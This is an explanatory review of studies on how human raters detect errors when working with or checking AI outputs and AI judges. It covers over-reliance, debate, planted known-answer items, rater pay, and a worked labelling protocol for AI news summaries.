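Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested a second pass in which professional translators reviewed error marks on news translations and could delete, change or add marks. The existing marks came from the translator reviewing them, another translator or an AI system, and the reviewers didn't know which. The ranges below cover two language pairs, Chinese to English and English to German. All figures are percentages of the marks present before the review.

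| Source of the existing marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10–11% | 6–8% | 81–83% | 30–41% |
| Another translator | 21–25% | 12–13% | 62–67% | 55–59% |
| An AI system | 25–29% | 23–28% | 48% | 174–202% |

Even people who reviewed their own work added at least 30% more marks, which suggests that they had missed many errors the first time. Translators working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems, so the large additions to the AI's marks only brought the totals up to roughly those translators' level.

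Riley and colleagues compared groups with no translators in common because they had no list of the true errors and so couldn't measure recall. For English to German, two groups agreed 57% of the time on how a pair of translations compared after one pass, and up to 66% after a second. Neither group had seen the other's marks, so copying can't explain the increase. But the groups could still share false alarms or miss the same errors.

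The researchers also tested whether reviewers would accept false marks. In one document per language pair, they marked one or two words at random as a major error, avoiding anything that any of three earlier translators had marked. Reviewers left 13% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German, and altered another 4–5% without deleting them. One translator kept 79% of the false marks, while the median translator kept 9% in one language pair and 14% in the other.

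A second human pass takes about as much work as another rating. For Chinese, reviewing AI marks took only 12% less time than marking from scratch, and for German only 2% less.

### Evidence without a verdict

AI help can raise recall considerably when people have little time. *GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that highlights suspected errors, proposes corrections and links each sentence to supporting passages in the source. Four raters had three minutes to check each news summary for planted errors. They caught 62% of the wrong words without the tool and 79% with it. The four were the best of 23 candidates, and the comparison covers only recall, so it doesn't show whether false alarms also rose. The tool may also help less with natural errors. In unaltered summaries by eight language models, it found only about 40% of the wrong words, though 95% of the words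 it flagged were wrong.

That test combined evidence with suggested corrections. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated different kinds of help. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The researchers concentrated on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, and unaided people did better. Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of its output:

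| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy where the AI was right | Raters' accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no AI output |

Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The AI's verdict helped more when the AI was right, but it did enough harm when the AI was wrong to leave no overall benefit. The interface had warned raters in several places that the AI could be wrong.

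Jain and colleagues also divided the work between people and the AI. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. They then replaced its 280 least confident verdicts, about 15% of the total, with the majority vote of human raters. Accuracy rose to 89.3% with unaided raters and to 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence.

In a later round, evidence no longer helped raters from the same pool, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. By then the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. These figures all measure accuracy against labels from other human raters, so they may not reflect errors that both groups missed.

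AI suggestions can also distort a test set. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw AI suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster, and their labels moved strongly towards the suggestions. The AI's measured performance improved when it was scored against these labels. The themes were partly a matter of interpretation, but a test set for factual errors could be biased in the same way.

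### Experts checking an AI judge

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI judge is wrong. The EduPanel system scores teaching videos for a particular kind of student. One AI agent lists the video's content and possible mistakes, another scores accuracy and coverage, and a third plays the student and scores the rest.

Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and use of examples, from 1 to 5. They first worked without AI help. In a second round, they saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each one and could revise their own scores. The instructions told them to verify the AI's output instead of copying it but did not mention that some of its scores were deliberately wrong.

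The researchers had replaced some scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. After they removed unsuitable cases, 26 planted errors remained. Experts disagreed with 44% of these errors, and with 10% of the AI scores that were close to the reference score. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Smaller errors were harder to notice here too, as experts caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

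At these rates, a typical expert rejected about 11 of the 26 wrong scores and 8 of the 80 sound ones, so about 59% of the rejections were right. That share would be lower in ordinary use if wrong scores were rarer.

Experts seldom revised their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI. On items with a planted error, they changed 21% of their ratings. Of those revisions, 17% (only about 11 of the 312 ratings) moved towards the wrong score, so the AI's mistakes did sometimes make an expert's rating worse.

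On items without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points in the second round. But a researcher had used the AI's comments to help set those reference scores. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against several references based only on the experts' first ratings. No group rated the videos twice without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

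Agreement also rose, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that EduPanel helps experts judge more consistently. The higher agreement does show more consistency, but everyone had read the same comments, so it isn't evidence that their ratings became more accurate.

The AI judge's value shows more clearly in a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation at first, but the AI caught the mistake. If any of these experts had given an independent second rating, they would probably have missed it too.

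The 44% figure measures how often experts recognised a bad AI score, not how often they would find a factual error in a video. A rater who is good at one task may not be good at the other.

### How to test for over-reliance

Over-reliance means trusting an AI's output more than its accuracy justifies. A rater may accept a false flag. A rater may also stop looking for errors the AI hasn't marked, and overall recall can hide this.

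Suppose an AI flags 60 of 100 errors and a rater accepts 95% of those flags. If the rater also finds 20% of the other 40 errors, total recall is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%. If the rater mostly stops reading the unflagged text and finds only 5% of those errors, total recall is still 59%, far above an unaided rater's 20%, but the rater now finds only 2 of the errors the AI missed instead of 8.

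A good test randomly assigns raters to work with or without AI help and includes four kinds of item whose answers the researcher knows:

| Item | AI output | What a comparison with unaided raters measures |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | Flagged | Benefit from correct help |
| Contains an error | Not flagged | Whether raters stop looking |
| Sound | Flagged | Whether raters accept false flags |
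| Sound | Not flagged | Other changes in false alarms |

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) used the second kind. It planted errors and deliberately left them out of the AI's marks. Raters who worked with those marks found 61% of the planted errors, compared with 54% for unaided raters, so there is no sign that they stopped looking for errors the AI hadn't marked. They spent 31 seconds per marked error, compared with 71 for unaided raters, but the AI had supplied many of the marks, so total working time may not have fallen much.

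One precaution is to hide the AI's output until the rater has recorded a judgment. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label what a speaker's words reveal about them, did this and then sent disagreements to an expert. In one case, the AI flagged a complaint about food not looking vegetarian as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the human raters had overlooked. Keeping the first judgment also lets researchers see how much the AI changed raters' minds.

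### Arguments for both sides

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with 507 people in five experiments. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

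Reading a debate raised a single judge's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only modestly better than guessing because there were only two answers to choose from. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. Combining several people's decisions after a debate by weighted voting, in which some votes count more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

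*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had similar results for claims about COVID-19. Among people who accepted the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they consulted a single adviser.

A fairer comparison is with an AI that gives its own best answer and is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a chatbot was right most but not all of the time. It was right on three of each person's four questions. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, slightly below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting its answers. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped when the chatbot was wrong but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

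Raters in these studies already knew which two answers were in dispute. When a long text contains a subtle error, someone first has to suspect the sentence that contains it. Debate may therefore be more useful for deciding whether a flagged sentence is wrong than for finding the error.

### Known-answer items

A researcher can measure a rater's recall by mixing in items with planted errors and counting how many the rater finds. Items without errors can be used to measure false alarms. The rater shouldn't be able to tell that either kind is a test. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that people can easily spot attention checks such as "What is the third word on this page?" and pass them while doing poor work on the real task.

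Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend testing raters with items that look like the normal work and have a very certain answer. In their experiment with online workers, such items were better than standard attention checks at revealing how people were working. An item with a certain answer can still be hard. For example, anyone who opens the news report can confirm that a passenger count is wrong, but raters may still miss it. If a researcher keeps only items that most raters get right, the test will leave out the subtle errors.

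Recall estimates are also more precise when there are more planted errors. A rater who finds 10 of 25 has a measured recall of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 61%. For a rater who finds 40 of 100, the interval is about 30% to 50%.

Raters should also say what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban, with expert notes on the flaws. Some of the programming items include an argument that rightly rejects a program but for the wrong reason. If raters only had to choose "correct" or "flawed", a rater who made the same mistake would get full credit.

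Even a precise estimate of recall on planted errors may not hold for natural ones. Suppose that a rater catches 90% of the conspicuous planted errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. The rater's measured recall is 55%. If 80% of natural errors are subtle, the rater's recall on those errors would be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. To reweight the results this way, a researcher needs to know what share of natural errors are subtle, and the errors that people have already caught will understate that share.

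Planted errors should also be rare, since raters may be more watchful when errors are common. But then each rater must read more text before the estimate is precise.

For preferences, which may have no known answer, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving raters some of the same comparisons twice. If a rater works carefully on a share *η* of items and guesses on the rest, the two answers should match with probability ½ + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2, where *δ* allows for careful people changing their minds. With *δ* at 0.1, a rater who is always careful should match 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items should match 86% of the time. This can detect guessing, but it can't detect a rater who overlooks the same false sentence both times, because the two answers will still match.

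### Pay, time and practice

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 88 papers on people making decisions with AI, found that most bonus schemes depended on performance, usually measured by accuracy. Accuracy is a poor basis for pay when errors are rare, because a rater who flags nothing is then nearly always right.

Suppose instead that a rater earns *a* for each planted error caught and loses *b* for each false alarm. If the chance of an error is *p*, flagging pays on average when *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, that is, when *p* is above *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the rater should flag only when an error is more likely than not. With £2 for a catch and a 50p penalty, the rater should flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The lower threshold should raise recall but also produce more false alarms.

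The bonus must also cover the time spent checking. If planted errors appear in 2% of sentences, a £2 bonus adds at most 4p to the average value of checking a sentence. Someone who could earn £12 an hour elsewhere gives up 20p for each minute of checking. The bonus would have to be £10 per planted error to cover one minute per sentence, so it's usually simpler to pay for the time directly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues use a mathematical model of self-interested raters to compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. In the model, as the number of checks *n* grows, the company's loss from not being able to observe quality directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with the threshold and 1/*n* with proportional pay. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to about 42% of its earlier size with the threshold and to 25% with proportional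 pay. These figures are calculated from the model rather than measured.

In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no detectable effect on their accuracy. This was a weak test, because the bonus depended on whether an AI model could improve by imitating the person's questions to the chatbot, and nobody earned it.

Their second experiment gave 106 freelancers much more time and money. Each answered 48 questions about law, surgery or Lojban after reading an AI's answer. They did about 20 minutes of online research per question and were paid $17.50 for each one completed. Half received the AI's suggestions about what to research. Accuracy was 73% with these suggestions and 74% without, while the AI was right 75% of the time. Research made people more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. Participants in a later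 wave could earn another $15 for each correct answer. They were right 74–75% of the time, compared with 72–74% in the earlier wave, but the instructions had also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the bonus.

There is better evidence that practice helps. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unaided accuracy rose by more than seven points between rounds, though part of that gain could have come from less able raters dropping out. None of these studies randomly varied time, pay or expertise while measuring the share of naturally occurring subtle errors that raters caught.

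### Whom to ask before adjudication

Adjudicators can correct only the items that reach them. Many projects send them only the items on which human raters disagree. Cecil and Freedman also sent them the items the AI judge flagged, following a practice from tests of search engines in which assessors review what people and systems have found.

A made-up example shows the advantage. Suppose 1,000 sections contain 100 errors. Each human rater catches 20% of the errors and wrongly flags 0.5% of the correct sections. An AI judge catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%. The raters and the judge work independently, and an adjudicator reviews every section that anyone flags.

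| Who reads the sections | Errors sent to the adjudicator | False alarms sent | Sections read by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 20 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Two raters | 36 | 9 | 2,000 |
| Three raters | 49 | 13 | 3,000 |
| AI judge | 70 | 9 | 0 |
| One rater and the AI judge | 76 | 13 | 1,000 |

One rater and an AI judge together find far more errors than three raters, with a third of the human reading. However, the judge finds 70 of those errors and the rater adds only 6. The rater would add fewer if both tended to miss the same errors, and more on subjects such as local customs, where people notice what AI judges overlook.

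The adjudicator should give a first verdict before reading anyone's objection, as physicians in the medical study did. Planting a few false comments in that study would have shown how often the physicians later deferred to a wrong one.

### A protocol for one project

Suppose a team has 1,000 AI summaries of news reports, each five sentences long, and wants to label every sentence for a test set. It could proceed in this order (all results are invented):

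1. Write the rules and try them on 50 summaries. The rules must settle, for example, whether a true detail counts as an error if it isn't in the news report. Two raters label the trial summaries and explain their disagreements, which measures how many come from unclear rules.

2. Prepare the known-answer items. An expert checks 100 extra summaries from the same models against their sources and plants one error in each, covering several types and levels of difficulty. The other 400 sentences serve as sound text.

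3. Have two raters label all 1,100 summaries independently, with the news reports open and no AI output. The team pays them by the hour. One rater finds 35 of the 100 planted errors, so that rater's recall on planted errors is 35%. The same rater flags 6 of the 400 untouched sentences. The expert rechecks these and finds that 2 contain real errors, leaving a false-alarm rate of 1%. The raters' labels on the original 5,000 sentences also give the raw counts for agreement.

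4. Run an AI judge on the same summaries without showing it the raters' labels. The planted errors measure its recall too, and show which errors it finds that people miss.

5. Send every flagged sentence to an adjudicator, who checks the source and records a verdict before reading the comments. The team adds 40 false comments about sentences known to be sound. If the adjudicator accepts 8 of them, the rate of acceptance is 20%, and the team should have a second adjudicator review verdicts that changed after a comment. In this example, 400 of the original sentences have a flag, and 250 turn out to contain an error.

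6. Check a random sample of the 4,600 sentences that nobody flagged. The expert verifies every claim in 300 of them and finds 6 errors, or 2%. That implies about 92 missed errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 34 to 198. The whole process therefore caught about 250 of 342 errors, a recall of 73%, with a plausible range of 56% to 88%.

7. Compare recall on planted and natural errors. If the rater from step 3 flagged 90 of the estimated 342 natural errors, recall on those was about 26%, against 35% on the planted ones. The planted errors were probably a little too easy, although the uncertainty in both figures is large enough that the difference could be chance.
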